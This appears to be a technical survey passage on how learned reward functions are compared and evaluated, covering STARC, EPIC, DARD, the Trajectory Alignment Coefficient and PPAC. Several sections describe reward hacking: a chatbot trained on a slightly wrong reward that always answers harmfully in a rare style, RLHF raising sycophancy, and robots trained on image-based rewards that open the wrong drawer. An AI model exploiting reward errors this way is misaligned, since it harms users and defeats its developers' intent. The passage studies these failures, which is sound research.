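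Skalse and colleagues object that DARD's canonical form may not rank policies as the original reward does, and that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD. They also show that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between the rewards is above 0. This example requires a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions, whereas Wulfe and colleagues sampled theirs from real behaviour. However, impossible transitions can also affect DARD under realistic coverage. In the corridor, two rewards that differ only for jumps of three positions have different DARD forms for ordinary steps.

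### Transitions missing from the sample

Researchers usually estimate these averages from a limited sample, which may lack many possible transitions. In the two-room example, suppose the sample contains no move from Y to X. The average reward for transitions that start in Y then comes only from staying in Y, which gives 1 under the user's reward and 2 under the shaped one. Canonical forms computed from the three remaining transitions no longer cancel the shaping, so the distance between these equivalent rewards rises from 0 to 0.86.

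*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) analyses this problem by writing the canonical form of a shaped sample as that of the unshaped sample plus a residual. It uses the residual to define a relative shaping error, with which it compares three methods. Its Theorem 1 assumes that the sample contains almost all forward transitions, which usually fit the environment's dynamics. The two-room sample would probably violate this assumption, since moving from Y to X is ordinary there.

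### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison, or STARC, is a family of distances. Each one applies to a single environment, with its own dynamics and discount factor. Skalse and colleagues define it in three steps:

1. Canonicalise: convert each reward R to a form c(R) that removes shaping and also ignores how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes. Rewards for impossible transitions therefore have no effect.
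2. Normalise: divide c(R) by its size n(c(R)), unless it is 0 everywhere.
3. Measure: calculate a distance m between the two results.

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

The canonical form that is easiest to compute is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

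τ gives the probabilities of the next state, and Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under any fixed policy π, such as random actions. The result is the advantage of action a, which is how much more the agent earns by taking a once and then following π than by following π from the start. Shaping lowers Vπ(s) by Φ(s), so the value function cancels the potentials. In the two-room example with random moves, VAL gives the same canonical rewards as EPIC, because every move is possible and equally likely.

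With the user's weights (.5, .5), trajectories P and Q score 5.5M and 4.5M. Subtracting the average and normalising gives (.71, −.71). The estimate (1, 0) gives the same result, so its STARC distance is 0, while the estimate (.44, .56) gives the opposite, (−.71, .71). STARC therefore correctly favours the first estimate, which leads to the right choice, even though its weight alignment was only .71, compared with .993 for the second. The STARC calculation uses the planning instance, so this result applies only to the choice between P and Q.

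### STARC's two bounds on regret

Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one. Skalse and colleagues consider any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which R₂ rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, so that optimising R₂ could replace π₁ with π₂. They measure the resulting loss against the range of returns that is possible under the true reward. Every STARC distance has an upper bound on this loss:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

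They call a distance with such a bound sound. Every STARC distance is also complete, meaning that some such pair of policies loses at least

$$L \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the rewards. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Karwowski and colleagues' projected angle has the same property, and Skalse and colleagues state that every STARC distance is within constant factors of this angle.

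The lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which may not include the policy a planner would choose. Suppose the outcomes A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the user, and the learned values are 10, 0 and 5. Subtracting the averages gives (5, 0, −5) and (5, −5, 0), with a cosine of .5. The STARC distance is .5 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though an optimal planner using the learned values goes to A and the user loses nothing. The user loses only if the agent moves from B to C, for example because training stops early or A is no longer available. STARC can be too strict for a developer who only needs the optimal policy in one fixed environment.

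Skalse and colleagues conclude that their distances are essentially the only ones with both properties, because any two such distances differ by at most constant factors. Those factors can be large, and the researchers prove that U and L exist but don't calculate them for a real task. A developer therefore can't determine from a STARC distance of 0.1 alone what share of the reward a policy could lose.

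### How EPIC can have a bound and still be unsound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on regret defined this way. This does not contradict Gleave and colleagues' theorem about EPIC, because the two papers compare the loss with different quantities. In that theorem, the limit on the loss grows with the size of the whole reward table, whereas STARC's limit grows with the range of returns that policies can achieve, which can be small even when the table is huge.

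An invented example makes this concrete. Action a always leads to room X and action b always leads to room Y. The user's reward is 1 for a and −1 for b, and the learned reward is the opposite. Both rewards also contain the same arbitrary values for impossible transitions: M if action a led to Y, and −M if action b led to X. With uniform distributions over rooms and actions, both rewards are already in EPIC's canonical form, and

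$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M^2+1}} \qquad \lVert R_1\rVert_2 = 2\sqrt{M^2+1}$$

The EPIC distance is .10 for M = 10 and .01 for M = 100. However, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward always takes the wrong action, so the user loses the full range of returns, which is 20 for γ = .9. EPIC's theorem still holds, because the size of the reward grows as fast as the distance shrinks. Their product is always 2, so the theorem's upper bound on the loss stays at 2,560. The STARC distance excludes the impossible transitions, so it is at its maximum for any M.

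Restricting the coverage distribution to possible transitions raises the EPIC distance to 1 here but doesn't help in general. If the shared values are instead 100 for impossible transitions from X and −100 for those from Y, they affect the averages in the canonical form, and the distance is about .01 even with this restriction. Skalse and colleagues also note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the two steps use different distributions, which Gleave and colleagues permit.

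Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, using two rewards that are nonzero only for one action in one state. One gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a small amount ε if it moves to a second state, and the other swaps the two values. Both rank policies by how often they take this action, whatever the dynamics, but the EPIC distance between them is above 0. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because if actions have no effect, every policy has the same return and regret is always 0. STARC avoids this problem because it is specific to an environment, and it gives all rewards a distance of 0 when actions have no effect.

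### How well STARC correlates with regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, including regret, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of .95. They generated two random rewards at a time and compared the first with 16 rewards at evenly spaced steps towards the second. Regret was the normalised loss from following one reward's optimal policy when evaluated under the other reward, averaged over both directions. The measures combined different canonical forms with different norms, which are ways of calculating a reward's size. The L₂ norm is Euclidean length, and the L₁ norm adds up absolute values.

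| Canonical form | Correlation with regret, L₂ norms | Best correlation with any norms tested |
|---|---|---|
| none, without normalising | .304 | .333 |
| none | .618 | .633 |
| EPIC | .778 | .830 |
| DARD | .782 | .861 |
| VAL without averaging over outcomes | .782 | .876 |
| VAL | .856 | .873 |

Plain Euclidean distance had a correlation of only .304, so both normalising and removing shaping help a great deal. With the same norms, VAL did better than EPIC in 40 of 42 cases. It was also less sensitive to the choice of norms. Its correlation was never below .70 after normalising, while EPIC's fell as low as .05. However, the best measure removes shaping but doesn't average over an action's outcomes, so it isn't a STARC distance. Its norm weights transitions by their probability, which may have a similar effect to averaging.

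The test environments put the original version of EPIC at a disadvantage. They were generated so that an action could lead to only about 5 of the 32 states with non-negligible probability, but EPIC weighted all 32 equally. Weighting the states by probability raised its correlation from .778 to .823, closing more than half of the gap to VAL with L₂ norms.

These correlations look much higher than Wilde and Alonso-Mora's averages of .41 to .45 for weight alignment, but the experiments aren't directly comparable. The 16 steps include very different rewards as well as many nearly identical ones with low regret, so high correlations are easier to reach than with purely random estimates.

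STARC distances are harder to estimate in continuous environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to four others, on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates were 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is as expected, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always adds to a sum of absolute values. Such estimates can be used to rank rewards, but not to give a guarantee about regret.

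### Comparing rewards without the true one

All three distances compare a learned reward with a known one, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest learning a proxy for the true reward from a large data set. The distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within .05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within .10 of the proxy, the learned reward is within .15 of the true reward. But establishing the .05 bound still requires at least some access to the true reward.

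They also suggest comparing rewards learned with different methods or data to see which ones form clusters. If several methods arrive at similar rewards, those rewards are more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods' data share a flaw. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, for example, different methods could agree on a reward that is wrong for positions behind the patient's head.

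The distances also differ in what they require from the environment. EPIC does not need the environment's dynamics, so it suits a reward whose future use is unknown. DARD needs a transition model and assumes that the dynamics stay similar. STARC with VAL needs only the ability to sample from the environment, but it must be recalculated for each new environment.

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

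A distance between reward functions can also show how errors in a learning method's assumptions affect the reward it learns. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, so it needs a model of how the demonstrator's reward leads to actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when this model is slightly wrong. They use a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, and assume the learner observes the demonstrator's full policy and fits it perfectly.

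If the demonstrator follows the exponential rule, misjudging the noise in its choices is harmless, because this error changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which doesn't affect STARC distances.

An error in the discount factor can matter far more. For any two different discount factors, however close, there are cases where the inferred reward is at least .5 away from the true one. Suppose a person discounts at .91 and the learner assumes .9. The learner can't distinguish a reward from the same reward plus .9Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Valid shaping at the person's discount factor would add .91Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so the learner's term is too small by .01Φ(s′). If one room has a potential of 1,000, the error amounts to a penalty of 10 every time the agent enters it. The penalty can be arbitrarily large because potentials have no upper limit.

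The same holds for errors in the dynamics. If the learner's model gives an action equal probabilities of leading to X or Y, adding 1,000 to the reward for X and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for Y leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the real probabilities are .51 and .49, the same change raises the expected reward by 20. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of .5 as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle is 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

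Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. Suppose a demonstrator following the exponential rule chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by .01. It takes the better one 50.25 per cent of the time. If the learner observes 49.75 per cent instead, it infers a reward with the opposite preference, at the maximum STARC distance from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of the demonstrator has this weakness if the set of possible rewards includes all rewards of some fixed size. The weakness remains at a fixed size because a reward can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny preference between actions.

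These theorems rule out guarantees but don't show how large the error typically is. A learner biased toward small rewards would not normally add a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward remains in the set. Limiting rewards to weighted sums of a few known features is one such restriction.

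## Prediction accuracy and trajectory rankings as substitutes

Computing a reward distance requires the true reward, which researchers do not have for a real person. Researchers can instead check whether the learned reward predicts the person's choices or ranks a set of trajectories as the person would. Neither check requires training a policy, but a reward that predicts choices accurately can still produce a bad policy, as Tien and colleagues found in their robot experiments.

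### How small the prediction error has to be

Fluri et al. work out when a small average error rules out a bad policy. In their set-up, the training data come from a distribution D over pairs of a state and an action. The error of a learned reward R̂ is its average distance from the true reward R over these data, as a share of the range of R (its highest value minus its lowest):

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\,|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|\,\big]}{\text{range } R} \le \varepsilon$$

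Regret here ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe for a given ε and L if every learned reward with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives an error level that makes D safe, provided that D gives every state-action pair some probability:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range } J}{\text{range } R} \cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a) \cdot L$$

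Here range J is the difference between the best and worst expected returns. The factor √2 is unnecessary because the visit frequencies of two policies differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) on any pair, which halves the simple bound on regret given earlier.

As in that bound, the strength of the guarantee depends on how often the rarest state-action pair appears in the data. With a million state-action pairs, keeping regret below .1 requires an average error below one ten-millionth of the reward range, even if range J is at its maximum.

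Fluri et al. prove the converse for a fixed ε, that D is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and the pairs it visits make up less than ε of the data. The harmful reward equals the true reward except on those pairs, where it takes the true reward's maximum value. Its average error stays below ε because it differs from the true reward on less than ε of the data, and never by more than the full reward range. But the bad policy earns the maximum at every step under this reward, so it is optimal.

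Fluri et al. give the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as different languages, and some of them will be rare in the training data. Suppose a refusal is worth 1, a harmful answer is worth 0 in any of 200 styles, and ε is .01. However the developer collects the data, at least one style makes up no more than 1/200 of it. A learned reward that gives this style 1.5 and is right about everything else has an error of at most .0075, which is below ε, yet the chatbot trained on it always gives the harmful answer in that style. No data distribution is therefore safe in this example, and Fluri et al. prove that the same holds whenever there are at least 1/ε bad policies that visit entirely different state-action pairs.

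They also show that many common training objectives, including comparison-based ones, have upper bounds in terms of this average error, so the negative results apply to them too. For policies trained without regularization, they find a set of linear conditions on D that gives an exact test of safety. Computing these conditions requires the true reward and the dynamics, so the test is useful only in toy examples.

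All of this concerns the worst case, because a single harmful reward function makes D unsafe even if no real learning algorithm would produce that function. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it is still unclear how many failures in practice have this cause.

### Regularised policies and language models

Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's probability distribution is from the reference's. If the data cover everything and the learned reward's error is small enough, the trained policy is still sure to beat the reference, unless the reference was already optimal for the penalised true reward. But Fluri et al. prove that some data distributions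 remain unsafe, though the bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data than it would without the penalty.

The usual formula for the best penalised policy shows why. For a single prompt, it chooses answer a with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability p = .000001 and a good one otherwise, and λ is .1. The harmful answer reaches a probability of one half when its learned reward exceeds that of the good answer by λ ln((1 − p)/p), or about 1.4. If its true reward is 1 lower than the good answer's, the learned reward is wrong by 2.4 on one answer in a million, an average error of .0000024. Making the harmful answer ten times rarer raises the required error by only .23 but cuts its weight in the data by a factor of ten. Language models spread tiny probabilities over an enormous number of possible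 answers, so Fluri expects the conditions for this failure to be common.

A high correlation between the learned and the true reward doesn't rule this out either. Rescale both so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference model's answers, and let ρ be their correlation there. Let g be the gain in average learned reward from training, and χ² the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the answers' probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

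$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \rho g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)}$$

With ρ = .9 and g = 1, the true reward rises by at least .46 if χ² is 2, but it may fall by .41 if χ² is 10. A correlation is therefore useful only with a limit on how far the policy moves. A limit on the KL divergence can still permit a very large χ². In the example with the harmful answer, the KL divergence is only about 6, but χ² is about 250,000.

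Prediction accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps in learned reward between answers, which the formula above depends on. In an invented example, the reference model gives a good answer with probability .1, a fair one with .3 and a bad one with .6. Their true rewards are 1, .5 and 0, and λ is .2.

| Learned rewards (good, fair, bad) | Pairs ranked correctly | Probability of the good answer after training | Average true reward |
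|---|---|---|---|
| (1, .5, 0) | 3 of 3 | .78 | .87 |
| (.02, .01, 0) | 3 of 3 | .11 | .26 |
| (1, 0, .1) | 2 of 3 | .92 | .93 |

The second reward model is perfectly accurate, but the policy trained with it hardly improves on the untrained average of .25. Dividing λ by 50 would fix that. The third model confuses the fair answer with the bad one but still trains the best policy, because it separates the good answer from the fair one more clearly.

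There is also empirical evidence that ranking accuracy on a fixed data set predicts behaviour after optimisation only imperfectly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards for robots, cites two 2025 papers for this finding, by Kim et al. and Wen et al. It also cites Shapira et al. (2026), who used the formula for the penalised optimum to explain why training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic. They confirmed the predicted direction by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

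### Correct predictions from the wrong function

In the cases so far, the learned reward was wrong in situations that the data hardly covered. A learned function can also predict every choice correctly and still be the wrong thing to maximise, if people's choices express something other than reward.

Most algorithms that learn from human preferences assume that a person comparing two short segments of behaviour prefers the one with more reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people respond to regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best decisions. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1. Two segments of two steps both earn −2, but one follows an optimal path and the other has a regret of 4. Most people would prefer the optimal one, while the usual model predicts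 that either is equally likely to be chosen. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that the regret model also fitted a data set of human preferences better.

If people do choose by regret, the standard algorithm fits the optimal advantage,

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where V\*(s) is the best achievable return from state s, and Q\*(s,a) is the best achievable return after taking action a there. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. It is potential shaping with V\* as the potential.

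Klassen's bicycle, without discounting, shows what can go wrong when the fit is not exact. Every forward move has an advantage of 0 and every backward move has an advantage of −2. Adding 1.5 to all of these values raises the totals of equal-length segments by the same amount. The shifted function therefore predicts the same choices between such segments with the same confidence, and no test of those predictions can detect the shift. But going forward and back now earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so an agent that treats the function as a reward goes back and forth forever.

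Knox and colleagues identify such loops as the main danger. The danger disappears if the highest learned value in every state is exactly 0, or if the agent takes the action with the highest learned value in each state instead of running reinforcement learning. When transitions are deterministic, the regret and total-reward models give the same preferences between complete trajectories from the same start.

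Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a case with a much worse outcome in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent moves between three states. The common state earns 0, and the agent can leave it only with a small probability at each step. It leads to an instrumental goal, which earns −1 and where the agent may stay or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal earns a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

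Suppose M is 20 and the agent leaves the common state with probability .01 at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average. If a learned reward is correct except that it assigns the instrumental goal 1 instead of −1, the three basic policies score as follows.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep completing the cycle | .19 | .21 |
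| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

The agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which is the worst possible policy. Any learned reward above about 0.2 for that state has the same effect. Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as mixing reward with value, since the instrumental goal is valuable only because of the states it leads to. By their definition, this learned reward is about 90 per cent reward and 10 per cent value.

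They also show that the mixture arises when people comparing two steps from the same state consider what each step makes possible later, as they plausibly do, but the learner assumes that they judge only immediate reward. With unlimited data, the standard method then learns the value function itself, up to a constant. In the example, the learned value is 18.6 higher at the instrumental goal than at the common state, and 19.8 higher at the terminal goal than at the common state. This function predicts the person's choices as well as any function could, but the agent again never leaves the instrumental goal.

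Knox and colleagues' agent does well and Marklund and colleagues' agent does badly because of the V\*(s) term. The advantage subtracts V\*(s), the value of the agent's current state, so the agent gets no reward for the value of the instrumental goal by waiting there. If a learner instead gives each state a fixed reward, the agent receives that value again at every step. When both options start in the same state, V\*(s) is the same for both, so the two functions can't be told apart from the person's answers.

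The three-state result depends on a goal that the agent can't visit often and a stepping stone where it can stay but receives a reward well below average. Marklund and colleagues expect many complex environments to have both properties, but their theorems cover only this small example. They also expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real learned rewards.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

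Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn agreement with a person's preferences into a score from −1 to 1. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. Without ties, TAC equals twice the prediction accuracy minus 1, so the two measures give the same information on different scales.

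In their example, a car can drive safely (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of driving safely and a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or .67. A designer can learn from this that the penalty for crashing is too small. It would have to exceed 90 for staying parked to rank above the gamble.

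TAC doesn't require the true reward, and positive scaling leaves it unchanged. Potential shaping leaves it unchanged too, but only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked on the same hungry-and-thirsty grid world as Booth and colleagues' participants. They saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and had to pick the better of two reward functions. To find out which was better, the researchers trained agents with three algorithms and 18 combinations of settings, so a lucky match between a reward and an algorithm was unlikely to decide the result.

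Participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time from the reward functions alone, 93 per cent with TAC and 95 per cent with TAC and a plot of the two rankings. They also rated the workload lower, at about 1.9 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point scale. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own evaluation metric, which also determined the right answers. The study therefore shows that TAC helps when the ranking behind it is correct, but not whether it helps when a real expert is inconsistent or mistaken.

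*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used a person's own judgements. Another eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a craft must land between two flags. All could see the returns their weights gave to 15 pairs of clips, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts in the group with TAC and 20 per cent in the group without it (p = .042, one-sided test).

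The groups were very small. In the group without TAC, the five participants' success rates averaged .20 with a standard error of .20, the largest possible for that mean. Rounding aside, this means that one participant's reward always worked and the other four never did.

The same paper reports training rewards directly on a smooth version of TAC, which replaces the count of correct pairs with a hyperbolic tangent of the difference in returns. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong, which may be rater errors, affect training much less than they do with the usual loss. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new loss gave progress along the track a weight of 7, compared with 0.5 for the usual loss, and the resulting agents drove faster laps (271 seconds against 278). In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two losses produced similar returns (1,011 and 991), while training on the built-in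 reward produced 2,540. Part of that gap may exist because the human raters wanted something different from what the built-in reward measures.

### One misplaced trajectory

TAC counts all pairs equally, but a planner's choice depends only on the top of the ranking. Suppose a planner chooses among 100 trajectories, and the learned reward ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are wrong, so the TAC is .96 and the accuracy is 98 per cent, yet the planner picks the worst trajectory. If another learned reward ranks the top 50 correctly and reverses the bottom 50, its TAC is only .51, but the planner picks the best trajectory and the regret is 0.

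Moving the worst of n trajectories to the top of the ranking gives a TAC of 1 − 4/n, so a larger test set makes this error harder to see. The score is .67 with 12 trajectories and .992 with 500. Muslimani and colleagues report that scores from 12 trajectories in their grid world correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but if a reward misplaces only one of the 1,200, a random sample of 12 leaves it out 99 per cent of the time and gives a perfect score.

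One recommendation is to rank trajectories that differ in kind, for example from agents partly trained on different reward functions. This is sensible because agents trained on a flawed reward are more likely to show the behaviour that the flaw encourages. But someone must still produce that behaviour before the test.

A better training loss can't remove the ambiguity either. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove that, with error-free ratings, the best solutions under their loss are exactly the rewards that order trajectories from different rating classes correctly. Narrowing this set would require extra assumptions. All of these rewards order the rated classes the same way, but they may rank an unrated trajectory completely differently.

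### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues try to extract more information from the same comparisons. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert and the rejected ones from a single worse policy. They train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories and use the preferred ones to estimate the expert's Q-function, the expected return after each action. Then they shift the imitator step by step towards actions that the Q-function rates highly, until it behaves like the expert. The intermediate policies form a ranking from worse to better. PPAC is the average Spearman rank correlation between this ranking and the candidate reward's ranking of the same policies.

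With five policies to rank, a reward that swaps the top two scores 0.9, the same as one that swaps the bottom two, even though only the first mistake changes which policy looks best. A reward that moves the worst policy to first place and keeps the others in order scores 0.

Wang and colleagues compared TAC and PPAC on five reward functions, from the true one to an uninformative one. In DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. HalfCheetah is the simulated runner that McKinney and colleagues used.

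| Reward function | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | .98 | .99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1 | .98 | .99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1 | .64 | .75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1 | .48 | .52 |
| Constant or random reward | −1 | −.94 | −.93 |

TAC gave a perfect score even to the reward with a large bonus, which Wang and colleagues say substantially diverts the agent. They conclude that pairwise comparisons are too coarse, but every pair in their data compares the same two policies, an expert and a half-trained version of it. The 50 pairs in HalfCheetah therefore amount to little more than one comparison, which any reward gets either right or wrong. This would explain why a random reward scored −1 rather than about 0. Following Muslimani and colleagues' advice to use varied behaviour would have made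 the test fairer to TAC.

The table also doesn't show whether PPAC predicts regret, because Wang and colleagues decided in advance which rewards were better and don't report how well agents trained on each performed. If the small bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, a score of .64 penalizes it too heavily.

Proposition 3.4 of the paper claims that every step of the ladder raises the policy's value in every state, but this is not true in general. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 5 or enter a room where the right action earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. At first it enters half the time and, once inside, takes the right action only 1 per cent of the time, so its expected return is 2.55. The expert would earn 10 by entering, so the update makes entering more likely. With the update's strength parameter α set to 5, the agent now enters 73 per cent of the time but takes the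 right action inside only 7 per cent of the time, and its return falls to 1.85. After another update it rises to 3.73. PPAC would therefore give the true reward a lower score for ranking these policies correctly.

The estimate of the Q-function is another weak point. Skalse and colleagues showed that optimal demonstrations don't reveal how bad a mistake is, and the order of the intermediate policies can depend on that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails when the estimate is unreliable. They also describe a high PPAC as closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, because it supports a reward only for the behaviour that the comparisons cover.

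### A defence of ranking over training a policy

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, prefer TAC to the returns of trained policies as their main metric. In their simulators for pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, training any policy takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal one is infeasible. They also argue that, with enough varied trajectories, TAC measures how a reward ranks all behaviour, while a trained policy tests only the behaviour ranked highest. They aim for a reward that matches what people want, whether or not current algorithms can learn from it.

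This position is reasonable for someone whose goal is to produce a reward function. The rankings that Booth and colleagues obtained from different algorithms hardly agreed, so a single trained policy is a noisy measure of a reward function's quality. Ranking the lower options correctly also matters when the best one becomes unavailable, as in Gleave and colleagues' example with three outcomes.

A deployed agent will follow the behaviour that its reward function ranks highest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate TAC on 500 trajectories that they saved while training a policy on the true reward. An agent trained on a learned reward may behave quite differently, and its behaviour may not resemble any trajectory in the test set. In the insulin task, their method achieved a TAC of .85, compared with .27 when a language model wrote the reward directly. This is a large improvement in agreement,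 but finding out how much healthier the simulated patients would be under the new reward would require training policies.

### When accuracy and success both look good

*CriticHack* tests these checks on robots whose rewards come from models that process camera images. Luo and colleagues trained a robot's policy against the reward model Robometer to open the middle one of several drawers. They recorded how often it opened that drawer and how often it opened only the wrong one. Before training, the rates were 17.2 per cent and 14.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

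| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own signal for task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on edited images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement with either reward model, and the usual accuracy check would also have looked fine. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

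This is hard to see in the overall accuracy because wrong-drawer attempts were only about 17 per cent of all failures. Luo and colleagues show that the overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies for each kind of failure, which implies that Robometer's accuracy on the other failures was about 91 per cent. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success, its overall accuracy would still have been about 76 per cent.

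To predict which failures will become more frequent, Luo and colleagues start from the formula for the penalised policy. An outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores lower than success. Suppose successes score .8, wrong-drawer failures .75 and all other failures .2. With the initial frequencies, the average is about .38, so training makes both successes and wrong-drawer failures more frequent and the other failures less frequent.

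They tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and could mistake another one for it. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements Robometer's errors would affect. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement but not in the other two. The check also gave the right prediction in all nine studies where they applied it. It requires only attempts by the initial policy, but somebody has to sort them by outcome and so has to anticipate the relevant kind of failure.

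The edited images in the last row of the table avoid the sorting. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, so that moving the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. On a physical robot arm, training with the original Robometer reward raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent. With the edited images, the failure rate was 10.8 per cent and the success rate was about the same.
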